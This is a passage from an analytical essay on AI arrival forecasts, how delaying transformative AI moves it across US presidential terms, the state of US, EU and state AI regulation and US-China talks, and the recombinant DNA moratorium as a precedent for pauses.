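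A much larger panel expects a far later date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) surveyed AI experts and superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, in April and May. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and 75 per cent by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that beats a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and that costs no more than five times as much to run as human labour.

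Sentinel, a group of forecasters who watch for global catastrophes, falls between these. It gave a range of 2028 to 2050 for superintelligence, with a median of 2039, assuming no slowdown or catastrophe.

In July 2026, the community's forecast date on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, was 23 August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The first question requires a single system to pass a short list of tests, including a version of the Turing test. The second has harder tests, including robotics.

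The table below shows what some of these forecasts imply for the two years before January 2029. The last two columns are rough arithmetic that none of the forecasters did, using the same assumed difference of 5 points.

| Forecast | Milestone | Probability in the window | Effect at the 2029 boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | at least 35–65% | at least 1.75–3.25 points |
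| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | roughly 50% | about 2.5 points |
| Christiano, in HeadTopics | Superintelligence | at least 33% | at least 1.7 points |
| Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten | AI that can do 90% of knowledge jobs | at least 25% | at least 1.25 points |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI, as judged by the panel | about 3% | about 0.15 points |

Several entries are minimums because the forecasters gave no figure for 2028. The panel's 3 per cent is a guess. Multiplying an 80 per cent chance of AGI this century by a 25 per cent chance that it comes by 2039, if it comes at all, gives a 20 per cent chance by 2039. Spread evenly over thirteen years, that is about 3 per cent for any two years.

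### Why the dates aren't comparable

The Metaculus figure in the table is larger than Christiano's, but it is for a much weaker milestone, since a system could pass a set of tests without changing society. jdinkla, who keeps a public tracker of AGI predictions, argues that much of the spread in published dates comes from such differences in milestones rather than disagreement about the evidence.

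That explanation doesn't account for the widest gap in the table. The Forecasting Research Institute requires less skill than the AI Futures Project does, since a 90th-percentile professional is easier to beat than the world's top expert. Its conditions on cost and commercial availability make its standard harder to meet, but they could hardly explain a gap of two decades, so the panel and the AI Futures Project disagree about how fast AI will progress.

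The forecasts also rest on different conditions. Since August, the AI Futures Project has explicitly forecast what will happen if development goes as fast as technically feasible. The boundary calculation requires the date at which AI would arrive without the particular delay in question but with every other likely obstacle still in place. Anyone who expects regulation, company pauses or a recession to slow AI would therefore need to move some of the project's probability to later years before using its forecast.

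A further complication is that the panel's question asks people to predict what the panel will come to agree on, which may differ from their own view of when AGI will exist. The Forecasting Research Institute revised *Introducing LEAP* after readers found an error in how it had first reported another question of this type.

The date AGI arrives is also different from the date it affects society. Alexander forecasts separately how long AI will take to spread through the economy once it is capable enough. One of his readers combined the two forecasts and got a one in sixteen chance that AI would take over half of knowledge work by 2030. The boundary calculation should therefore use the 25 per cent if the decisive choices come when AI becomes capable, but a figure closer to 6 per cent if they come when AI replaces workers.

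### How far the dates have moved

In 2025 the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates later, and in 2026 it moved them earlier. In April 2025, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described in detail a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. That December, the *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before then.

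Three months later, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates earlier again. Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. An Automated Coder is an AI good enough at coding that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The change came partly from new measurements and partly from judgement. Kokotajlo had assumed that an Automated Coder would need to complete, with 80 per cent reliability, tasks that take a person three years. He cut the task length to one year because a new model from Anthropic impressed him.

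The August update changed little, but the METR report had a large effect in November. Lifland's median for a Superhuman AI Researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. Under the group's most aggressive model, the chance of so much acceleration by November had been less than 4 per cent. When Lifland and colleagues kept only the model runs that matched METR's estimate, the median date was February 2027. Their simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. They called their analysis of what the model had got wrong highly preliminary.

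Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also shortened his estimate. In December 2025 he said AGI could be five to ten years away. By October 2026 he expected it in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). The inauguration is in January 2029, so on his estimate AGI could arrive under either administration. He also acknowledged that he had chosen some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take the technology more seriously.

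The Metaculus forecast moved the other way for part of this period. In December 2025, jdinkla recorded its date for weakly general AI as October 2027, and by the following July that date had slipped by ten months. That was before the METR report.

Over nine months, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel raised its forecasts of AI's impact by 2040. On a ten-point scale of historical importance, the experts' average rose by 0.2 and the superforecasters' by 0.39. These forecasts do not cover when AGI will arrive. The panel may still be too cautious. Its median forecasts for the longest software task that AI could complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of 2026 were between three and four hours, and a model reached three hours and six minutes before the survey closed.

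Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts had also underestimated it. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. This is a reason to give the panel's 3 per cent less weight than its size suggests. But forecasters who were right about those 18 months could still be wrong about what it takes to automate all knowledge work.

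Forecasters should not extrapolate from past revisions, because anyone who expects to move their date earlier next month should move it now. In November, thezvi made a similar complaint, saying that many of the people who changed their minds after the METR report could have done so months before. The reversals since 2025 are better evidence that any current date is uncertain than that dates will keep moving in one direction. Even large revisions can have modest effects at the boundary. If new evidence raised someone's probability for the window from 30 to 70 per cent, the assumed effect would rise from 1.5 to 3.5 points.

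### Why a median isn't enough

Two forecasters can agree on the median date and still disagree about the effect of a delay. Suppose both think there is an even chance that transformative AI arrives by January 2031 but spread the probability differently. The figures are invented, and the difference in risk is again 5 points at each boundary.

| | First forecaster | Second forecaster |
|---|---|---|
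| January 2027 to January 2029 | 40% | 10% |
| January 2029 to January 2031 | 10% | 40% |
| January 2031 to January 2033 | 10% | 30% |
| Later or never | 40% | 20% |
| Effect of a two-year delay at the 2029 boundary | 2 points | 0.5 points |
| Effect at the 2033 boundary | 0.5 points | 1.5 points |

If the administration that takes office in 2029 is safer and the one that takes office in 2033 is more dangerous, the delay lowers the first forecaster's estimate of the risk by 1.5 points and raises the second's by 1 point. The two forecasters should therefore disagree about whether the delay reduces the risk, even though they agree on the median arrival date and on how safe each government would be.

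Real forecasts are lopsided too. When *AI 2027* appeared, its writers considered 2027 the most likely year, but their medians were later, as they explained in a note added that November. A year can be the most likely one even when most of the probability falls after it. One of the forecasters explained on the AI Futures Project blog that evidence for later dates may also make the group less certain, because it spreads the probability over more distant years.

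Public debate tends to omit this detail. When Kokotajlo pushed back his forecast dates in 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus declared in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that AGI was not coming in Trump's second term. He also said that Kokotajlo now agreed with him that AGI would probably not arrive this decade. The first claim makes the boundary effect zero, but someone who accepts only the second might still give AGI a 30 per cent chance of arriving before January 2029, which makes the effect 1.5 points.

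Publishing more points on the curve helps, but they may not cover the years that matter. The Forecasting Research Institute gives three dates for its experts, and the earliest is 2039. Those dates are consistent with the experts putting almost no probability before 2029 or putting 8 per cent there, so the effect at the boundary could be anywhere from nearly zero to 0.4 points. A panel's median also doesn't reflect how extreme the outlying forecasts are. If one expert in ten put 40 per cent in the window and the others put 1 per cent, the median would be 1 per cent and the average about 5.

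For a two-year delay, the most useful forecast would give the probability that transformative AI arrives in each year up to 2033. Whether it is more likely to arrive in 2045 or 2055 makes no difference at either boundary.

### When arrival takes several years

Transformative AI may not arrive on a single day, as the discussion so far assumes. thezvi lists several events that people might mean by its arrival, including the point when AI takes over AI research, the first large effect on the physical world, and the "Point of No Return", after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. These could be weeks or years apart. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander estimates the gap between AI that can do 90 per cent of knowledge jobs and AI that is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90 per cent of fields. He gives a 25 per cent chance that the gap is less than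 one year, 50 per cent that it is less than four, and 75 per cent that it is less than ten.

If the decisive choices are spread over an arrival period, a delay moves only some of them across the boundary. The same calculation applies, using the expected share of decisive choices that fall in the window instead of the probability of arrival in it. Suppose someone is certain that the arrival period will run from January 2027 to January 2032, with equally important choices throughout. Two of the five years come before the 2029 inauguration, so a two-year delay moves 40 per cent of the choices past it. With a 5-point difference in risk, the effect is 2 points, the same as for someone who sees a 40 per cent chance of a sudden arrival in the window. The delay also moves the final year's choices, another 20 per cent, past January 2033.

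The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* illustrates how sensitive the effect of a delay is to timing. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence over the course of 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measurable quantities were progressing at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. If that continued, the same transition would last from late 2027 to mid-2029, with about 70 per cent of it falling before the January 2029 inauguration. A two-year delay would move all of that 70 per cent into the next administration, an effect of about 3.5 points. A six-month delay would move only about a third of the whole transition.

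By July they had raised the estimate to about 75 per cent. At that pace, the stretch would run from about August 2027 to the end of November 2028, just before the inauguration. A small change in the measured pace is enough to determine whether the stretch falls under one administration or two. Neither set of dates is the group's forecast. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in computing power and staff to slow progress, before accounting for any help from AI.

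The length of the period is as uncertain as its start. In the August update from the AI Futures Project, Halstead adjusted his simulations of the time from an Automated Coder to AI that beats the top experts. In three-quarters of them he capped it at two, five or ten years, to allow for AI speeding up hardware production. In a quarter he set a minimum of six months, to allow for bottlenecks that might be missing from the model. A six-month period would almost certainly fall within one presidential term. A ten-year period would span at least two inaugurations, and a two-year delay would move only a fifth of the choices from before each inauguration to after it.

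The weakest part of this method is that it treats all choices as equally important. If a company's decision to hand its research over to AI settles most of what follows, the date of that decision matters far more than the rest of the period. That date matters less if the outcome depends more on later laws about who controls the systems. A delay may also move some choices more than others. For example, a pause in training holds back new models, but governments still have to decide what to do about the ones already in use.

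A delay can also split a period that one administration would have handled alone. An arrival period from January to December 2028 falls within a single term, but a six-month delay would put the inauguration in the middle of it. Under the share-of-choices method, the risk would be a mixture of the two administrations' risks. The true risk could be higher than either if the new officials have to learn the job during a crisis, or lower if they reverse a bad decision while there is still time.

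## Are governments becoming more or less able to handle advanced AI?

Governments are gaining legal powers over AI companies but losing some capacity and accountability, so the parts of the institutional term *b* are moving in opposite directions. Most leading AI companies are American, and the US federal government has fewer staff than in January 2025. Political scientists also judge that the checks on it have weakened. Specialist bodies that test AI models have grown from nothing since 2023. Cooperation among rival companies, and between the US and China, still consists mostly of promises.

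### The general quality of government

The World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators, the usual starting point for comparing governments, rate more than 200 countries and territories on six qualities, including government effectiveness, regulatory quality, and voice and accountability. The scores combine surveys of households and firms with expert assessments, and each has a published margin of error. In the 2023 data, the United States ranked in roughly the top fifth of countries for effectiveness and somewhat lower for voice and accountability. Those figures predate the present administration, and newer editions also lag because each covers an earlier year and reputations change slowly. For most of the series' history, the Bank set the world average to zero every year, so the scores show whether a country has risen relative to others but not whether governments as a whole have improved.

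V-Dem, a research project at the University of Gothenburg, measures something closer to accountability. Several thousand country experts rate features such as how far courts and legislatures constrain the executive, and a statistical model adjusts for experts who rate more harshly than others. For 2024, V-Dem counted 91 autocracies and 88 democracies, the first time in about two decades that autocracies outnumbered democracies. In its report on 2025, V-Dem reclassified the United States from a liberal democracy to an electoral democracy, where elections are still competitive but checks on the government between elections are weaker.

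Some political scientists suspect that experts have become gloomier faster than conditions have worsened, since simpler counts, such as how often governments lose elections, show less decline. The US midterm elections of November 2026 offer some support for this view. Trump had warned of mass voting by noncitizens and filed lawsuits in two states, but after his party lost both chambers of Congress, he said he would accept the results, according to WSVN's *Democrats win the US House and Senate*.

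The most concrete figures are for staff. Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office, said in November 2025 that about 317,000 people had left the federal government that year and 68,000 had joined. That shrank the workforce by roughly a tenth, from about 2.4 million at the start of the year. Those who left included technical specialists whom agencies had only recently recruited, because the administration began by dismissing probationary staff, who have the weakest job protection. Kupor's office later started a programme to hire about 1,000 technologists for two-year terms.

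All these measures are poor guides to how a government would handle advanced AI. They average performance across areas like schools, roads and tax collection, but a few dozen specialists and a handful of senior officials may make the important decisions about AI. The measures also don't account for whether a government has jurisdiction over the companies developing it. Denmark scores near the top on almost everything, but it has no frontier AI company to regulate.

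Even an index designed for one kind of emergency can mislead. In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States first and the United Kingdom second in the world for pandemic preparedness, but both suffered heavily from COVID-19. Later analyses that adjusted for population age and undercounted deaths found the index more informative than it first appeared. But its designers could learn from past epidemics, and anyone designing a similar index for transformative AI would have no past cases to draw on.

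### Specialists inside the state

The public bodies that examine advanced AI are new and small. The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute inside the Commerce Department, and Congress gave it about $10 million in its first year. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and directed it towards national security and competition with foreign AI. The UK AI Security Institute, which also dropped "safety" from its name in 2025, reported that year that it had annual funding of £66 million and more than 100 technical staff. The EU AI Office reported more than 125 staff, but many of them write policy or support industry, so its headcount isn't directly comparable with the UK's.

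These bodies differ more in their access to models than in their size. The American and British bodies test models before release because companies agree to let them. In June 2026 Trump ordered a wider scheme for the government to scrutinise frontier models before release. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, links the scheme to the cyber risks of the newest systems. The scheme is also voluntary, so a company that disliked the results could stop cooperating. The EU AI Office can demand information and access, and since August 2026 it has been able to enforce those demands with fines.

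None of these bodies existed at the start of 2023, so government expertise has clearly grown, but it may still be falling behind AI development. METR's researchers estimated that AI at Anthropic is improving about twice as fast as before. If AI at a leading company is improving that quickly, a government testing team that grows by 10% a year will understand a shrinking share of what it has to examine.

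Expertise also helps only if people with power use it. The Kennedy and Johnson administrations had plenty of information that their policy in Vietnam was failing, but they continued it. A government could likewise ignore a testing institute's warning about a dangerous model, especially if acting on it meant holding back a national champion.

### Laws and their dates

Legal power is where governments have gained most. The table shows the main changes as they stood in early December 2026.

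| Date | Change | What has happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | The European Commission can enforce EU rules on general-purpose AI models | Took effect on schedule |
| Autumn 2026 | California creates a process for validating AI auditors | Newly signed |
| January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents | Amended before taking effect |
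| December 2027 | EU duties begin for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring | Postponed from August 2026 |
| From 2028 | Illinois requires safety audits | Not yet in effect |
| August 2028 | EU high-risk duties begin for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices | Postponed from August 2027 |

The EU's powers over general-purpose models, the kind that underlie chatbots and AI agents, matter most for transformative AI. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and fine its provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. It can also require a company to withdraw a model from the European market, but it can't stop companies from training models outside the EU. The postponed duties concern particular uses of AI, such as hiring, so their postponement probably affects job applicants more than it affects transition risk.

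The American state laws deal mostly with plans, incident reports and audits. They would help a regulator who might otherwise learn of an accident from the news. But a company that has published its plan and reported its incidents can generally build a more powerful system without government permission.

Each of these dates is a boundary date, as described earlier. If a delay moved the arrival of transformative AI from autumn 2027 to autumn 2028, the technology would be subject to both sets of high-risk duties and probably the first Illinois audits, as long as none of the dates changed again.

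Federal action could also override much of the state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a spending bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). But that December, Trump set up a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws in court and barred states with "onerous" ones from some broadband funding. In March 2026 the White House asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and in July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal rules override conflicting state laws.

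None of these steps after the Senate vote is a statute, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the Commission has the authority to override state law. But states may weaken their laws even without a court ruling. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's broad AI law, and that the state replaced it with a law based on notices before any court ruled. EPIC says the change removed many important safety and testing requirements.

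The leading bill in the House of Representatives, the FRONTIER Act, would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. As introduced in July, it would stop states from adding new requirements on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November one of its two sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, published an outline of a version that would override only state laws weaker than the federal standard. She had not released the full text by the end of the month.

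### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 leaders of Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI in general and doesn't imply a system far beyond human ability. In the one-page Accord, each company promises to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent external auditor, and have a board committee oversee both.

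The signatories have no legal duty to do any of this. According to Crowell & Moring, the Accord says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn the steps into law. The Biden administration had already obtained voluntary safety commitments from a similar group of companies in 2023, when models were far less powerful. Still, a board that has received an auditor's warning will find it harder to claim ignorance later. The FRONTIER Act also contains many of the Accord's principles, so Congress could make them compulsory.

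Cooperation between the companies also carries a legal risk. The signatories plan to meet regularly to set standards, and plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. Competition law is meant to stop rivals from jointly restricting output, and a shared slowdown can look like that. Companies that wanted to slow down together might therefore need a government's permission as well as its encouragement.

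On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and the other members are Kupor, Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. All four already have other senior posts. The Force is to consult companies, religious organisations and other groups, and to report within 120 days, around the start of February 2027. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* found no sign that it would enforce the Accord, and Trump's announcement did not state any powers for it. Clayton has pointed to finance as a model, where regulators and banks worked out ways of measuring risk together, but financial regulators can also compel a bank to act on the result.

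### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Before the meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*).

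Trump and Xi Jinping met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. No written statement after the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi asked for better coordination on safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. This is compatible with Bessent's version but much vaguer.

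Xi had made a narrower commitment with Joe Biden in November 2024, when both affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new commitment covers far more, but it doesn't define a major operation or give either side a way to check on the other. It also doesn't define human involvement, so an officer who approved every machine recommendation within seconds might still count as involved. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, worries that without clearly defined limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on such recommendations.

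The incident channel could be more useful, but it needs institutions that both countries may still lack. If an AI agent from one country accidentally broke into the other's power grid, a quick message might stop the victim from treating it as an attack. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need a domestic system that makes companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other and find technical staff to run the channel. In the United States, the duty to report comes from state laws such as New York's. Without a federal duty, officials in Washington might learn of an incident only if the company chose to tell them.

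Both governments were also competing hard that week. Three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, and Beijing objected. Trump said he and Xi both wanted to regulate AI, according to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. But at the Shenzhen summit he rejected "any form of globalist regulation". Chris McGuire, a former US national security official, thinks the modest results from September may already be close to the most the relationship allows. In his view, China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up.

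The dialogue has produced a commitment that one side describes in more detail than the other, and plans for a channel whose rules remain unclear. Either could become a working arrangement. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the two presidents expected to meet again in Miami in December, which would be an early test of both.

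### The midterm elections

Willingness to regulate AI has risen sharply in the US Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that from January 2027 Democrats will hold at least 259 seats to 173 in the House, and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Some members want to go much further than audits. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative, has called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on artificial superintelligence.

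The new Democratic majorities still can't legislate alone. Trump has vowed to veto Democratic bills, although Landers (2026), in *Midterm voters rebuke Trump, handing Democrats both chambers of Congress*, reports that he also promised to work with Democrats. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which would require 11 Republican senators and about 30 Republicans in the House. Republican support on that scale is possible, given the 99 to 1 vote on state laws and the support in both parties for some frontier safety rules. But Congress can enact only measures that many Republicans support or that Trump is willing to sign.

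It is also unclear what voters wanted. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that 56 per cent of respondents in one exit poll called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote, and that voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. The poll combined the two subjects, but someone who votes against a data centre because of electricity bills may have no opinion on catastrophic risk. Voters were also thinking about prices, the war with Iran and corruption, so the result is weak evidence of a mandate for frontier AI law.

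Congress also has to decide how to organise its work on AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker of the House, had not ruled out a special committee, but some incoming committee leaders lobbied against one to protect their own jurisdictions. In the states, Democrats increased their governorships to 30 and took full control of six more governments. Lau and colleagues think the states may act faster than Congress.

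### Two views of the present administration

In March 2025 Ben Buchanan, who had advised the Biden White House on AI, told Ezra Klein of the New York Times that he expected extraordinarily capable AI within a few years, quite likely during Trump's second term. He thought the government wasn't ready. One reason was that private companies had paid for modern AI, whereas the US military had paid for much of the early work on nuclear weapons, space flight and the internet, so officials knew those technologies first-hand.

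Buchanan was partly describing the record of his own administration, which had left behind voluntary testing and limits on chip exports but no settled plan for AI's possible effects on jobs. One harsh response to the interview was that officials who really expected such systems so soon, and had done so little, could not have understood what they were saying. Another response was that the government he described no longer existed. Some institutional knowledge usually survives a change of president, but Trump's officials set out to break with their predecessors, and many of the people who held that knowledge left.

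Supporters of the administration focus on competition with China, so they think a government handles AI well if it clears obstacles for its own companies and restricts China's access to chips. Vice-President Vance told an AI summit in Paris in February 2025 that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future of AI. Bessent calls America's technological lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Some defenders of the staff cuts add that AI will soon do much of officials' work, so a smaller state that adopts it quickly could become more capable. But if AI arrives later than they expect, the government will have cut staff before AI can do their work.

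Trump's supporters can also point to his dealings with Xi. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, says that Trump's confidence in America's lead gives him more leeway to approve talks on AI, although Chan thinks a grand bargain is very unlikely. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem as long as the two of them were in charge. If cooperation depends on their relationship, delaying transformative AI until after Trump's term ends in January 2029 would mean losing that cooperation.

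Some of these disagreements are about facts and others are about what governments should be trying to achieve.

| Dispute | What evidence could settle | What depends on aims |
|---|---|---|
| Federal rules for frontier models | How much they would slow American companies, and how close China is | How much risk to accept for growth and national advantage |
| Cuts to federal staff | Whether AI tools can replace the lost expertise in time | How large and independent a civil service should be |
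| Overriding state AI laws | What conflicting laws cost, and how much harm they prevent | Whether one standard matters more than the strongest protection |
| Agreements with Beijing | Whether each side keeps them | What limits the US should accept in return for limits on China |

People on both sides are often more confident than the evidence justifies. An industry economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster adoption of AI, so the estimate depends almost entirely on his assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption and what that costs. Better data could improve the estimate, but it wouldn't persuade someone who wants states to be free to go further than Washington. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith,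 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group that published the estimate, told a panel in December that the real question was whether the country had a harmonised approach. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah on the same panel, objected to a proposed three-year limit on state action because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

A low opinion of this administration isn't by itself a reason for delay, since nobody knows who will lead the next one.

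### A stronger state or an accountable one

Some reforms would make the federal government more effective at handling AI by removing checks on it. A single national rulebook would be easier to enforce than fifty state ones, but it could also stop states from challenging one administration's choices. The Federal Trade Commission is a smaller example. It is designed to have five members, with no more than three from one party, but Trump dismissed its Democrats in 2025, and the Commission proposed its statement on state AI laws by a vote of 2 to 0. An agency without dissenters can act faster, but it may also be more likely to spare companies the president favours or target those he dislikes.

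The Super Intelligence Force raises a similar concern. An intelligence chief leads it, and it reports to the president and his chief of staff. Intelligence agencies' knowledge of cyberattacks and foreign rivals is a good reason to involve them, but they also work in secret. If the Force gained early access to the most powerful models without any duty to inform Congress or the courts, the government would become more capable, but there would also be a greater danger of somebody in government using the models for their own ends.

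Divided government strengthens accountability but can make it harder to pass laws. From January 2027 Democrats can demand documents and question officials and company executives under oath, and they have promised to do a lot of both. But a Congress and a president who block each other may fail to pass a law that both parties broadly want. Deadlock protects against a president who wants to use AI to escape the limits on his power, but it may also make the government too slow to stop a careless company. Whether divided government lowers transition risk therefore depends on which of these is the main danger.

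Some measures improve both capacity and accountability. When a law requires companies to publish their safety plans, regulators learn what to inspect and voters learn whether the regulators are doing their job. Independent auditors can also serve both purposes if their findings reach legislators as well as the executive. These measures are safer for someone who doesn't know who will be in office when transformative AI arrives.

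### How far ahead can anyone see?

Legal dates can be hard to forecast, even though legislators announce them years in advance. The EU postponed its high-risk duties by a year or more, and Colorado replaced its law. Election results are also uncertain. Republicans initially expected to keep the Senate safely in 2026, but they lost it by 12 seats. Political willingness to act can change within weeks. In late October the New York Times reported that US intelligence officials suspected a woman close to Nvidia's chief executive of working for China, and by the end of November members of both parties were pressing for tighter controls on chip exports.

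The psychologist Philip Tetlock found in a long study that political experts' forecasts became little better than chance at around five years. Forecasts about American politics and AI probably stop being useful sooner. Until January 2029, the broad setting is fairly predictable: the president opposes most regulation, Congress wants more of it, and states will keep legislating unless a federal law or a court stops them. After that, a forecaster has little basis for saying whether the political part of *b* is positive or negative, and should allow for large values in both directions.

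Staff and expertise change more slowly than politics, which makes them easier to predict. Agencies that lost experienced people in 2025 will probably still be short of them after the 2028 election, whoever wins. A new president who wanted a large technical staff would have to spend the first part of the term hiring it.

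## Do institutions use extra time, or do they learn only as AI advances?

A government can recruit and train inspectors while AI isn't advancing, but it can't study how a new kind of system fails until somebody has built one. *Time-driven change* is change in institutions that happens as years pass, whether or not AI advances. *AI-driven change* happens because AI advances, through incidents, experience or new tools. A pause lets time-driven change continue but interrupts AI-driven change, so its value depends on how much institutions change in each way.

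### What a pause adds

Suppose institutions cut the transition risk by 1 per cent with every year that passes, and by a further 4 per cent with every year's worth of AI progress. At the normal pace, the institutional rate *b* from the earlier formula is then 5 per cent a year. During a complete pause, AI makes no progress, so *b* falls to 1 per cent. Someone who extrapolated the normal rate through a two-year pause would expect the risk to fall by about 10 per cent, when it would actually fall by about 2 per cent.

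A pause delays AI-driven learning but does not prevent it. If transformative AI is five years' worth of progress away, institutions will meet the same series of more capable systems with or without a two-year pause, but the pause gives them seven years of time-driven change instead of five. It can therefore improve institutions only through time-driven change. Without any such change, they are no better prepared when transformative AI arrives, and the world has faced two more years of background risk. If time-driven change is negative, for example because agencies keep losing staff, they are worse prepared.

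This arithmetic assumes that institutions learn instantly. If they instead need 18 months to turn a lesson into a working rule, they will always be using rules designed for the AI of 18 months ago. If AI starts to improve twice as fast, as METR's researchers estimated it had at Anthropic, those rules will be behind by what used to be three years of progress. An 18-month pause would let institutions catch up, but a longer one would not help further in this way. Halving the speed of AI progress would halve the gap for as long as the slowdown lasted.

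*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines a similar gap between what AI systems can do and people's capacity to control them. The paper points out that neither quantity has an agreed measure, and that a growing gap may still leave enough of a safety margin. So the lag is a useful way to think about a pause, but nobody can yet measure it.

A pause can also make institutions prepare faster. If research can't restart until officials have written rules and found people to enforce them, everyone who wants it to restart has a reason to help them do so. A recession that delayed AI by the same amount wouldn't create that incentive.

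Government testing bodies have grown since 2023, but AI has advanced over the same period, so their growth doesn't show whether time or AI progress caused it. Two pauses in biology are more informative because time passed while the research was stopped.

### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it inside bacteria. Paul Berg at Stanford was planning work with genes from a virus that causes tumours in animals. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, worried that such genes might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium common in laboratories and in the human gut. Berg couldn't rule out a danger to his staff, so he postponed the work.

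In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international conference. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls the postponement the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science and says researchers universally observed it.

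They quickly made use of the time. NIH had its committee by October 1974. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California, along with lawyers and journalists, and decided that most of the work could resume under strict rules. NIH issued formal guidelines in June 1976. The moratorium lasted only seven months, but the process from letter to guidelines took 23 months.

The guidelines matched each type of experiment to a level of containment. The lowest level was ordinary good practice, and the highest required airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out. Some experiments also required bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million could be expected to survive outside the laboratory. After Asilomar, the prospect of strict rules led the microbiologist Roy Curtiss and his group to create such a strain, which took them about a year.

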